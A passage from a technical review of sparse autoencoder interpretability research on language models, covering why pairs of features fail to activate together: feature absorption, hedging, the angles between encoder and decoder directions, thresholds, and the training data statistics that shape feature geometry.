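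These yes-or-no measures don't record how strongly the features fire. Costa and Tolooshams measure separately how often a pair fires together and the average product of its two activations on the tokens where it does. Suppose one pair fires together on 1,000 tokens in a million with an average product of 2, and another on 20 tokens in a million with an average product of 100. Multiplying frequency by average product gives 0.002 for both. The second pair is far more promising for a joint search because its features are already strong together on some tokens, but a count of shared tokens would score the first pair fifty times higher.

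Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, also use activation strength. They linked features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 over the tokens of one prompt. To test the resulting groups on questions about countries, they switched off the group for the country in the prompt and turned up the group for another. The model then answered for the other country in 96 per cent of cases on average. The same procedure worked in 48 per cent of cases for verbs. Of the studies here, this one has the best evidence that features that fire together also act together. But the linked features are in different layers, so a link may only show one property passing from layer to layer.

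A single number can also summarize how features fire together across a whole dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) calculates the effective rank of the table of all joint activations, which is roughly the number of separate patterns needed to describe them. A low value means that the SAE keeps reusing a few combinations of features. The effective rank doesn't show whether two particular features ever fire together.

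### What a count of zero can show

If two features never fire together in a corpus, they may be unable to, or the corpus may be too small. The number of tokens needed to distinguish these cases depends on how often each feature fires. The table assumes that the two features fire equally often and independently. Its last column gives the number of tokens in which they should fire together three times on average, which still leaves about a 5 per cent chance that they never do.

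| Each feature fires on | Expected meetings in 2,048,000 tokens | Chance of no meeting | Tokens needed for three expected meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 205 | practically 0 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 13% | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 98% | 300 million |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 99.98% | 30 billion |

If two features each fire on 1 per cent of tokens but never on the same one, something keeps them apart in ordinary text. Features that each fire on only 0.001 per cent of tokens could easily never fire together by chance. Many real pairs are too rare for the absence of joint firing to be informative. With 30 of 24,576 features active on each token, the average feature fires on about 0.12 per cent of tokens, and a few very common features raise that average, so most features fire less often.

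The table also overstates how many chances the corpus gives features to fire together, because neighbouring tokens are not independent samples. A feature that fires on 20 tokens may fire on all of them in a single passage, in which case the corpus contains only one context where it could fire alongside other features.

Joint maximisation could supply the missing evidence for rare pairs. The 30 billion tokens needed to check a pair of very rare features in ordinary text would be enough for about 32,000 EPO searches with the settings Thompson and colleagues used. A search also tests whether both features can be strongly active at once, which counting how often they fire together doesn't show.

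When two common features never fire together, searching for an input that activates both can test whether the cause is the text or the model and its SAE. People may seldom write about both subjects at once, as with Wonder Woman and drug legalisation, but a search can try inputs that combine them. Alternatively, the text may contain both properties while one feature fails to fire. Bolik and colleagues tested this in toy models by comparing the features active on a combined input with those active on each part alone. Sufficiently wide SAEs kept nearly all of the features, but in SAEs on real models, adding an adjective switched off many of a noun's features. A low count of joint firings in real text can therefore understate how often the underlying properties occur together.

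Counts of how often features fire together could also help researchers choose which pairs to search. The best candidates for real exclusion are pairs that would be expected to fire together hundreds of times but never did. Pairs with similar firing rates that fire together as often as expected could serve as a comparison group. If the same search regularly activated both features in the comparison pairs but failed on the others, a weak search method would be a much less likely explanation for the failures.

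## The case that the autoencoder has divided one concept

SAE training can keep two features from firing together because they are closely related, even though this makes them look unrelated. The training penalty discourages firing two features where one would do, so the SAE does better when related features fire on different tokens. A failed search for a way to activate both may therefore be a sign that the two features overlap in meaning.

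*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have identical decoder directions and still never fire on the same input, even when the reconstruction is perfect. It also proves that two features with perpendicular decoder directions can always fire together, with their activations in a fixed ratio.

### One concept, several features

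The simplest way an autoencoder can divide one concept is feature splitting, as when a larger SAE has separate features for algebra and geometry instead of one for mathematics. Suvorikova and colleagues describe an idealised version in which the narrow features all have the same decoder direction as the broad feature, and each copies the broad feature's activation on a different share of the inputs. With four narrow features and equal shares, each has an activation similarity of 0.5 with the broad feature and 0 with the other three, on a scale from 0 to 1.

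Comparing the features' effects on the model would not reveal the connection either. Researchers sometimes remove each feature in turn and check whether the model's output changes in the same way on the same inputs. Two features that never fire together score approximately zero on this test, even if each has the same effect on the output when it fires.

*A is for Absorption* reports a split of this kind in an SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B. One feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". A classifier using both features was clearly better at detecting the letter than one using only the best single feature, whereas for the letter "N" a second feature hardly helped.

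A joint search on the two "L" features would probably fail, because no token starts with both a capital and a lowercase letter. That result would be correct about tokens, but it wouldn't show that the features have nothing in common, since both detect the letter L. Whether the pair exists depends on the SAE, as the researchers found more splitting in SAEs with fewer active features per token.

### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

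In feature splitting, each feature does what its label suggests. Feature absorption is harder to notice, because a general feature fails to fire on some tokens where it should, and a more specific feature fires in its place. *A is for Absorption* reproduced the effect in a toy model with four true features, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others in a 50-dimensional space. One, f0, was present in 25 per cent of inputs, and the others in 5 per cent each. The SAE had exactly four features and was trained on sums of these directions.

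When the true features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then let f1 occur only when f0 was also present, as "short" can occur only where "starts with S" is also true. The SAE still recovered the two independent features, but it no longer represented the parent f0 and the child f1 separately. The SAE's feature for f0 fired only when f0 was present without f1, and its feature for f1 added both directions to the reconstruction.

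A simple version of this solution uses f0 − f1 as the parent feature's encoder direction and f1 as the child's, with no bias. The decoder directions are f0 for the parent and f0 + f1 for the child.

| Activation vector | Parent feature | Child feature | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | 1 | 0 | f0 |
| f0 + f1 | 0 | 1 | f0 + f1 |
| 3f0 + f1 | 2 | 1 | 3f0 + f1 |

In the second row, both true features are present at full strength, but only the child feature fires. The parent feature doesn't fire because the dot product of f0 − f1 with f0 + f1 is 1 − 1, or 0. The reconstruction is still perfect because the child feature also supplies the parent's direction. In the third row, f0 is strong enough to outweigh the subtraction of f1, so both features fire.

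Training favours this arrangement because it lowers the penalty. The researchers proved this by varying the degree of absorption δ from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The reconstruction is perfect at every value of δ, and the average total activation of the two features is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that parent and child occur together and p₁₀ is the probability that the parent occurs alone. In the toy model these are 0.05 and 0.20, so complete absorption lowers the total from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the child feature has to reach about 1.41 to reconstruct f0 + f1, and the total is about 0.27, which is still lower than without absorption. The researchers saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active features directly instead of penalising their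 total activation.

### What absorption would do to a joint search

None of the four named pairs in the joint searches is a parent and its child, so the following is a deduction from the toy model. If an activation vector contains f0 at strength p and f1 at strength c, the parent feature's activation is p − c (or zero if that is negative) and the child's is c. When p is at least c, the two activations add up to p. If the model can represent the parent concept at a strength of at most 10, a search could reach activations of 5 and 5 or 8 and 2, but never 10 and 10.

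A researcher would see two features that can both be active but can't both reach their maximum at once, which is roughly what Shabalin and colleagues saw with Wonder Woman and drug legalisation. Hamblin and colleagues found the same linear trade-off in one pair of image neurons. In the toy model, though, the trade-off comes entirely from the SAE's encoder. When both features are at 5, the model is representing the parent at its full strength of 10.

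Absorption between the two features probably doesn't explain the Wonder Woman pair, since neither subject is a special case of the other. A third feature could still be involved. If the SAE has a feature for a particular drug that has absorbed part of the general legalisation feature, the general feature may be inactive on the tokens where we would look for it.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of f0 varied slightly in the toy model, the parent feature activated at 1.00 on f0 alone but at 0.22 when f1 was also present. When f1 occurred without f0 in 5 per cent of cases, the parent feature activated at 0.67 alongside the child. A corpus count would record both cases as ordinary co-activation, but a joint search that requires high activations could still fail.

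### "Short" starts with S

In one SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 fires on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 fires there instead, and its other top examples are all variants of "short".

To check whether feature 1085 had taken over the information about the first letter, the researchers prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off each feature in turn. Switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the feature that points along the "starts with S" direction, which they had found with a linear probe. Feature 1085 is about a fifth as aligned with the probe as feature 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so the two contribute similar amounts in that direction.

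In the best direct evidence for overlap, a probe showed that the model represented "starts with S" on a token where the matching feature was silent. Probes could also help with a failed pair. If a probe detects both concepts on a token but only one feature fires, the SAE has missed one of them. If the probe detects only one concept, the model probably isn't representing both.

### How common absorption is

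To measure how often this happens, the researchers counted the tokens whose first letter a probe could identify but on which all of the letter's own features were inactive. Of these tokens, they called one absorbed if another feature was slightly aligned with the probe's direction and affected the model's answer much more than any other feature did. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

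"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones for Gemma 2 2B and the researchers' own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It plots the rates by layer and sparsity instead of giving one overall figure. The rates rose as SAEs became wider and as they used fewer active features, and they varied widely between letters.

The measure probably misses many cases. It leaves out tokens where the letter's feature fires weakly, as in partial absorption, and tokens where several features together represent the letter. It can also only be used up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that the model has already copied the letter to a later position, and switching off features on the original token has little effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a softer measure that counts partial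 absorption, and applies it to families of concepts as well as to first letters.

However, spelling favours absorption. Every token for "short" starts with S, while most related concepts are linked less strictly, and absorption in the toy model was weaker when the child feature could occur without the parent. Absorption rates for letters may therefore be higher than for an average pair of related features.

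### When one feature replaces a whole family

An SAE can also merge the children of a parent concept into a single feature. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this pays. They modelled each child, such as apple or banana, as a shared parent direction (fruit) plus a part of its own with length α, at right angles to everything else. If k children are present, the SAE can fire k child features and reconstruct the vector exactly, which costs λk, where λ is the price of each active feature. Or it can fire one parent feature and lose the children's own parts, which costs λ plus an error of α²k. The parent feature alone is at least as cheap when

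λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α at 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. If only one child is present, using the parent feature alone is never the best choice, because it incurs the same penalty as the child feature and reconstructs the vector less well.

If trained SAEs follow this rule, siblings that often appear together should tend to share a feature, and siblings that usually appear alone should have their own. Researchers would then find separate features mostly for siblings that seldom appear together.

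An exact comparison of the losses on simulated data matched the formula to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings, and trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16. The evidence from a real language model, Pythia-160M, is less direct because Zhang and colleagues measured how closely decoder directions lined up with parent and child concepts, not which features fired. Held-out families followed the predicted order, with partial rank correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11.

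### Too few features, or too few active ones

Absorption requires an SAE with a feature for each of the two concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the case where there is room for only one by training an SAE with a single feature on two true features. When the two occurred independently, the SAE's feature matched the more common one. When the second could occur only alongside the first, the SAE's feature included some of the second, at about a quarter of the strength of the first. When the second was less likely to occur alongside the first than without it, the SAE's feature included a negative amount of the second.

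Hedging occurs when one autoencoder feature blends two concepts. It comes from the reconstruction error, which is smaller on average for a blended feature than for a correct feature that ignores the second concept. Raising the sparsity penalty did not remove the blending when the second concept depended on the first or tended to be absent when the first was present.

An SAE with enough features can make the same mistake if it is allowed to use too few of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five true features, of which two were present on average. An SAE that could use two features per input learned all five correctly. When they started an SAE from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 features on average, training moved it away from that solution. Four of its features each took on some of the fifth true feature, with a positive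 sign if the true features tended to occur together and a negative one if they tended not to.

In a larger toy model with 50 true features, of which 11 were present on average, the SAE could activate only 5 of its own features at a time. The trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88, so training to reduce this error favored incorrect directions.

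Negative blending could make unrelated features suppress each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry feature that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter because the two subjects rarely appear in the same text. Suppose subjects A and B have directions at right angles, and their features have the encoder directions A − 0.25B and B − 0.25A. If the model represents both subjects at a strength of 8, each feature reaches only 6. Wonder Woman and drug legalisation rarely appear together either, so GPT-2 might represent both fully while the SAE lowers both activations. The conflict would then come from the SAE, but it wouldn't mean that the features share a concept.

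The effect may be widespread. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of heavy blending below about 200 active features per token, and classifiers that used the SAEs' features also performed best at around 200. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. The GPT-2 Small SAE in the Wonder Woman search averaged about 54, but GPT-2 Small is a much smaller model and may need fewer active features.

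### Concepts that always occur together

If two true features always occur together at equal strength, an SAE can reconstruct the vectors that contain them equally well with two separate features or with one feature for their sum. Reconstruction alone therefore can't determine which is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) discusses this limit. The sparsity penalty favours the single feature, whether or not the model uses the two concepts separately. A joint search can't detect this merging, because the SAE has only one feature to search on.

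Proofs that SAEs can find the true features rule out this case by assumption. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that their training method recovers every true feature if the data follow their statistical model and the true features rarely occur together and point in sufficiently different directions. The guarantee in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise covers true features that are extremely sparse and don't overlap. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), little is known about whether the dictionaries of real SAEs allow a unique answer.

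### Siblings that share a parent

In some SAEs the general feature stays active alongside the more specific ones, while the specific features rarely fire together. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found this in SAEs trained on embeddings of about 425,000 scientific paper abstracts. They linked features that often fired on the same abstract and grouped them into families, each with a frequent, general feature as the parent and rarer, more specific features as children.

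In the three astronomy SAEs, a child typically fired with its parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with a sibling. In the three computer science SAEs, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. The method partly builds in this result, because it keeps the strongest links when it forms the families. The SAEs also took one vector per abstract as input, rather than one per token, so siblings that never fired together never fired on the same abstract, which is a stronger separation than never firing on the same token.

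When searching for joint activation, the family that the features belong to matters more than the exact ratios. If two features do not fire together but a third regularly fires with each of them, the two are probably alternatives within one broader subject.

### Autoencoders that make similar features exclude each other

An ordinary SAE calculates each feature's activation separately, so it has to learn any exclusion through its encoder directions. A matching-pursuit SAE, proposed in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, builds exclusion into the calculation. It picks the feature that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on what is left.

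Suppose two features have similar directions, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation vector is (4, 1). Ignoring biases, an ordinary encoder with these directions gives activations of 4 and 3.8. A matching-pursuit SAE picks the first feature at 4 and subtracts (4, 0), which leaves (0, 1). The second feature's match with this remainder is only 0.6, so it fires weakly or the SAE picks another feature instead.

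A matching-pursuit SAE can keep many similar features as long as it doesn't use them on the same input. On vision models, the feature directions in matching-pursuit dictionaries overlapped more than those in ordinary dictionaries across all features, but less among features that were active together. Two features that never fire together in such an SAE may well be near-duplicates.

The existing joint searches on language models used SAEs that compute each feature separately, so this result applies to them only by analogy. The method also picks features greedily, which doesn't guarantee the best combination, and assumes the model's activations can be explained one perpendicular step at a time. The researchers' results on language models alone are preliminary.

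### Whether better autoencoders remove the problem

Someone who thinks features exclude each other because they are separate could reply that all of these are faults of poor SAEs. Some evidence supports this. The toy SAEs in *Feature Hedging* learned correlated true features correctly when they had enough features, and those in *Sparse but Wrong* did so when the right number of features were active. Chanin and colleagues also measured hedging in real SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features. They added 64 new features, continued training and checked how far the old features moved along the new directions. Hedging fell sharply as the SAEs grew wider but never reached zero.

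Making an SAE wider has the opposite effect on absorption, making it more common. A Matryoshka SAE is meant to prevent absorption by training nested groups of features. The first group has to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first and second groups together, and so on, so general features in the first group can't rely on specific features in later groups. But the first group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so hedging increases. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing how much each group counts in training, but neither problem disappeared.

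*From Flat to Hierarchical* reached a similar conclusion by comparing SAEs on a tree of 20 true features. The tree had 11 parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but gave siblings negative overlap that the true features didn't have, which could make it harder to activate two siblings together. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both levels when siblings were only moderately similar, but did worse when they were very similar.

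Redesigned SAEs could therefore help identify which exclusions come from the SAE. A researcher could find features for the same two concepts in several SAEs on the same layer, including an ordinary one and a Matryoshka one, and repeat the joint search on each. If the pair fails in one SAE but succeeds in another, the first SAE probably caused the failure. If the pair fails in all of them, the cause is more likely to be the model, or a search too weak to succeed in any of them. Matching features across SAEs is the hard part, because even two SAEs with the same design and training data can learn different features.

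## What the geometry of the activation space allows

Two features can limit each other's activation even when the SAE has represented both concepts correctly, because both are computed from the same activation vector. That vector generally can't point exactly along both encoder directions at once, so each feature activates less than it would alone. The size of the reduction depends on the angle between the two directions.

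### The highest equal response

Suppose the activation vector x has length R, and two features have encoder directions e₁ and e₂, each of length 1. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Leaving out the bias, the two responses are

r₁ = x · e₁ and r₂ = x · e₂

The lower response can't exceed the average of the two, which is x · (e₁ + e₂) / 2. For a fixed R, the average is largest when x points along e₁ + e₂. The length of e₁ + e₂ is √(2 + 2c), so

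min(r₁, r₂) ≤ R √((1 + c) / 2)

When x points along e₁ + e₂, the two responses are equal, so the limit can be reached. Either feature alone could respond at R.

| Angle between encoder directions | c | Highest equal response |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.87R |
| 90° | 0 | 0.71R |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.50R |
| 154° | −0.9 | 0.22R |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

The 90° row matters most, because two unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Two unrelated features could then both reach only 71 per cent of their separate maxima at once. When a search finds both features high but neither at its maximum, as happened with the GPT-2 pair, the cause may be this limit rather than a conflict between the two subjects.

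For perpendicular directions, the possible responses satisfy r₁² + r₂² ≤ R², so the boundary is a quarter circle. Raising one feature to 0.9R still leaves up to 0.44R for the other. Hamblin and colleagues saw a stricter, linear trade-off in one pair of image neurons, with each at about half its maximum. If two SAE features with perpendicular encoder directions showed the same trade-off, the angle alone would not explain it.

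### How far the limit applies to real models

The calculation assumes that the features have no bias, that every activation vector has the same length, and that the model can produce a vector in any direction, but none of these assumptions holds exactly.

A negative bias makes the limit tighter. If R is 10 and each feature has a bias of −3, either feature alone can reach 7. If the two features are at right angles, they can each reach 7.07 − 3, or about 4.1, at the same time, which is 58 per cent of the maximum for either one alone.

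Usually, though, vector length makes it easier to activate both features strongly. Activation vectors vary in length from token to token, and a search may find a longer vector for the pair than the one that produced either feature's corpus peak. A feature's peak also tends to use only part of the vector. In the Wonder Woman search, about 54 features were active on an average token. If they contributed equally and at right angles, each would account for only about 14 per cent of the vector's length.

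The activation ratio compares a feature with its corpus peak, which may be far below R. For two features to both reach a peak of p, the vector needs a length of at least

p √(2 / (1 + c))

If the vector's length is 100 and both features peak at 30, perpendicular features can peak together because that takes a length of only 42. The required length rises to 95 at a cosine of −0.8, which is just possible, and to 134 at −0.9, which is impossible. When peaks are small compared with the vector, the geometry therefore rules out only pairs that are nearly opposite. The 71 per cent figure applies to features that take up the whole vector at their peaks, so it explains the shortfall of the GPT-2 pair only if those two features take up nearly all of it at theirs.

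The third assumption makes the limit too generous, because a model produces activation vectors only from prompts. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) studied vectors altered by adding a steering direction, for example one linked to refusing harmful requests. It looked for prompts that would produce the altered vectors naturally and reported evidence that none exist. Prompts might also be unable to produce the vector along e₁ + e₂. However, matching a vector exactly is much harder than activating both features. In GPT-2 Small, two features fix only two numbers and leave the other 766 dimensions free. Still, the result shows that raising two features by hand is no evidence that a prompt could raise them.

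### Encoder and decoder directions give different answers

The limit depends on encoder directions, but researchers often compare features by their decoder directions, which can give the opposite answer. Take two features in two dimensions with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. Suppose each encoder must recover its own feature's strength with no contribution from the other feature. The only encoder directions that do this are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), whose cosine is −0.6.

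If both features are present at strength 5, the activation vector is (8, 4) and both encoders correctly return 5. The decoder cosine would put the highest equal response at 89 per cent of the separate maximum, while the encoder cosine puts it at 45 per cent. The 45 per cent figure is too low in one respect, because the vector that most activates the first encoder contains a negative amount of the second feature, which the model may never produce. If negative amounts are excluded, a vector of the same length can raise the first feature alone to 8.9, and the joint value of 5 is 56 per cent of that.

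Real SAEs show part of this pattern. Costa and Tolooshams trained several types on Pythia-160M, some with the encoder forced to copy the decoder and some without this constraint. When the encoder had to copy the decoder and had no bias, pairs of features that were often strongly active together had directions close to perpendicular or slightly opposed. When the encoder and decoder could differ, the decoder directions of such pairs tilted towards each other, while each feature's contribution to the other's encoder output stayed near zero. An SAE can therefore let two related features overlap in the reconstruction and still detect them separately. Costa and Tolooshams did not show that the separation is exact on every input, but their result makes a positive decoder cosine poor evidence that two features can peak together.

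The near-opposite pairs of dense features are nearly opposite in both their encoder and decoder directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* multiplies the cosine between two features' encoder directions by the cosine between their decoder directions, and scores each feature by its highest product with any other feature. Most features that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. Such a feature and its partner can each reach at most 0.22R at the same time. The researchers also removed the space spanned by the dense features from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the remainder. It learned very few dense features, so these pairs seem to come from the model rather than from an accident of SAE training.

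Some of the feature pairs don't have a fixed meaning. In one layer 12 pair, one feature was active on facts about casinos and the other on a search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features were active on healthcare and a press conference. Failing to activate both features at once would therefore not show whether casinos and buyers can go together.

The score rose strongly with how often a feature fired, so the rare, specific features that researchers tend to choose for joint searches are less likely to have a near-opposite partner. Exactly opposite pairs are also rare. A direction has only one exact opposite, so unless the SAE contains duplicates, a dictionary of 24,576 features can hold at most 12,288 such pairs among its 302 million, or about one in 25,000. Opposite directions are therefore a poor explanation for failing to activate a randomly chosen pair together, though they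 are a good one if the pair was chosen because its features never fire together.

### Thresholds and competition between features

Thresholds can prevent two features from activating together even when the geometry only limits their joint response. Suppose two features have perpendicular unit encoder directions and JumpReLU thresholds of 8, and the activation vector has length R = 10. Either feature's response can reach 10 alone, but the highest value both can reach at once is 7.07, so no vector of that length activates both. If the thresholds were below 7.07, the same directions would allow both features to be active.

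A TopK SAE keeps only the K most active features on each token, so a feature that narrowly misses the top K is set to zero however well its direction matches the activation. A joint search on such an SAE therefore has to get both chosen features into the top K on the same token. With K at 40, this requirement should rarely exclude either of two features that are both near their peak activations, but it could easily exclude one that is only moderately active.

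Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how often a feature with a suitable decoder direction fails to fire. Bal built a toy model that compresses 32 true features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well, then trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on its activations. For each of the 22, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign, then presented the true feature alone 500 times and checked whether that SAE feature fired.

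In an SAE with K set to 4, two of the 22 matches never fired, although their decoder directions were almost perfectly aligned. In a poorer SAE with K set to 13, 17 of the 22 never fired. According to the abstract, 77 per cent of features that pass the usual alignment test, a cosine of at least 0.90, never fired, but only one of these 17 matches passed it. When Bal retrained both SAEs under stricter controls, two of 22 aligned matches never fired in the better SAE and three of 18 in the poorer one.

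All five cases had the same cause. The toy model had stored two true features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned a single feature for their shared axis. That feature fired whenever one of the two was present and never for the other, because the encoder discards negative values. This differs from feature absorption because neither true feature is a special case of the other. Bal attributes most of the earlier failures in the poorer SAE to competition, in which other features keep displacing one with a reasonable direction.

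When Bal set one of the silent features to a negative value, the true feature's output rose strongly while the other outputs barely moved. A direction can therefore work for steering even if the matching feature never fires for the concept.

A small check on a real model found the same kind of failure. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and looked for matches in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Only seven concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those matches never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate a failure rate. Bal tested features one at a time, so the check did not measure how often a second strong feature pushes the first out of the selection.

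### How training data sets the angles

Toy models show why some true features end up opposite each other. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), features that tend not to occur together are more likely to share space, especially in opposite directions. The paper's models give correlated features perpendicular directions if there is room, place them close together if there is less, and merge them into one if there is less still.

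Two features can share an axis with little loss as long as only one of them is present at a time. If feature A adds to a number h and feature B subtracts from it, then max(0, h) gives A and max(0, −h) gives B. Shi and colleagues note that as two such features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost completely, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

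The arrangement fails when both properties are present. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives an example in which A at 0.6 and B at 0.3 add up to the same vector as A at 0.3 alone. No method of reading that vector can distinguish the two cases. If a language model stored two properties this way, a joint search would fail because the model had lost the information, and a better SAE would not help.

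Samanta and colleagues also measured how often this geometry arises without being imposed. They trained 1,200 small autoencoders with 2 to 16 hidden dimensions on random inputs of varying sparsity. Whenever A and B would both have been present, a gate removed one of them with a set probability. They counted the encoder directions of A and B as opposite if the cosine between them was below −0.9.

| Probability that the gate removes one of the two | Opposite runs (of 240) | Share |
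|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 61 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 76 | 32% |
| 0.75 | 89 | 37% |
| 1 | 116 | 48% |

The largest single increase, from 13 runs to 61, came when the gate still allowed three quarters of the joint occurrences. Samanta and colleagues warn that the gate also makes A and B individually rarer, which itself affects how a model shares its dimensions. If each is present in half of all inputs, the full gate cuts that to 37.5 per cent. If each is present in a tenth, it cuts that only to 9.5 per cent. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of A and B occurring together less often. Even when they never occurred together, they were not opposite in about half of the runs. A quarter of the runs had 16 dimensions, presumably enough to give every input its own direction.

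These inputs had no other structure, whereas properties of real text are correlated in many ways. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested how such correlations affect the angles between features by training ten models in each of several settings and comparing the angles between the same features in different models. When all the inputs were correlated with one another, the angles agreed closely, with an average correlation between models of 0.80 to 0.92. With uncorrelated inputs it was about 0.17. The data therefore largely determine which features conflict in the correlated setting, so a pair that excludes each other in one language model might well do so in another trained on similar text. With uncorrelated inputs, the conflict is mostly an accident of one training run. Repeating a failed joint search on a second model could help show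 whether the conflict comes from the data or the training run, provided that researchers can find the matching features.

Correlated features can also improve each other's readouts. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to compress lists of which words appear in passages of Wikipedia. The true features were the 10,000 most frequent words, apart from common function words, so the researchers knew which features were present in each passage. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so the presence of "December" raised the readout for "Christmas". This is usually right because the two words tend to appear in the same passages. When it was wrong, a negative bias and a ReLU removed much of the error. The directions for the months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months they accompany.

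This arrangement was more common when the autoencoder had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The researchers explain the effect of the penalty by the total squared weight each solution needs. Giving every feature a full-length direction needs a total roughly equal to the number of features, while exploiting the correlations needs a total equal only to the number of dimensions.

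The same data can produce very different angles between features, depending on the number of dimensions available. Prieto and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With very few dimensions, the features lay around a circle. With 6 to 10 dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they were all perpendicular to one another. If the features were evenly spaced on the circle and the encoder directions followed them, two neighbours could both reach 0.97R at once, but two opposite features could not respond together. With 12 dimensions, any two features could both reach 0.71R. A model's capacity can therefore determine whether a joint search succeeds, even if the concepts and the training data stay the same.

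### Storing an exclusive pair on one axis

An ordinary SAE needs two features to represent opposite ends of an axis because its activations can't be negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the K activations with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative, so one feature can represent two opposing concepts.

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) developed an SAE whose features are positive when their input is above an upper threshold, negative when it is below a lower one, and zero in between. In their example, one feature represents "pressure too high" with one sign and "pressure too low" with the other. They tested the SAE at three places in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 16,384 features, it explained almost as much of the activations' variance as an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768, or slightly more.

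In such an SAE, no input can activate both ends of a feature, because one number can't be positive and negative at once, so there is no need to search for one. But this exclusion is informative only if the two ends are real opposites, and in a blinded audit, judges could seldom name an opposition between them. One feature had "Parent Revolution" on one side and tokens for media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. If two unrelated patterns share a feature in this way, they exclude each other only because sharing a feature saves space.

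Wieciech and colleagues also tested the design on artificial pairs of opposite true features in two dimensions. When only one pair was active at a time, a single SAE feature could represent both members of a pair. When two or more pairs were active on the same input and the SAE had one feature per pair, this happened for fewer than 5 per cent of pairs. The researchers don't claim that this arrangement holds in real activations, where dozens of features are usually active on each token.

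Each signed feature behaved like a single axis under intervention. Increasing it and decreasing it moved the model's output in opposite ways, whereas two ordinary features with nearly opposite directions did not act as opposites. So opposite directions in an ordinary SAE are not enough to show that two features are the two ends of one variable.

### When angles predict a failure to combine facts

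Angles between representations can also predict whether a language model will succeed at combining two things. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with questions such as "What year was the author of *1984* born?" They kept only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately. For each part, they took the residual stream vector at the last token and subtracted the average vector of similar prompts, because the type of prompt otherwise dominated the angles. They then calculated how closely the two vectors aligned, without running the combined question.

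The model failed more often when the vectors were closely aligned than when they were nearly at right angles. When the researchers grouped the questions by alignment, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was −0.855. Grouping averages out the differences between individual questions, so alignment is a weaker predictor of whether the model answers any single question correctly.

A second test used facts in other languages. The researchers compared the vector for a fact stated in English with the directions along which activations vary most in text from the target language. In every language they tested, the overlap predicted errors better than the overall failure rate did.

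The researchers also trained small transformers on artificial commands that combine actions such as "jump" with modifiers such as "left" and "twice". Models that saw a larger share of the possible commands developed representations that were closer to being at right angles to each other. In each model with middling accuracy, the alignment score ranked the commands by difficulty significantly better than chance. Training on more combinations of concepts may therefore be one cause of their directions moving apart.

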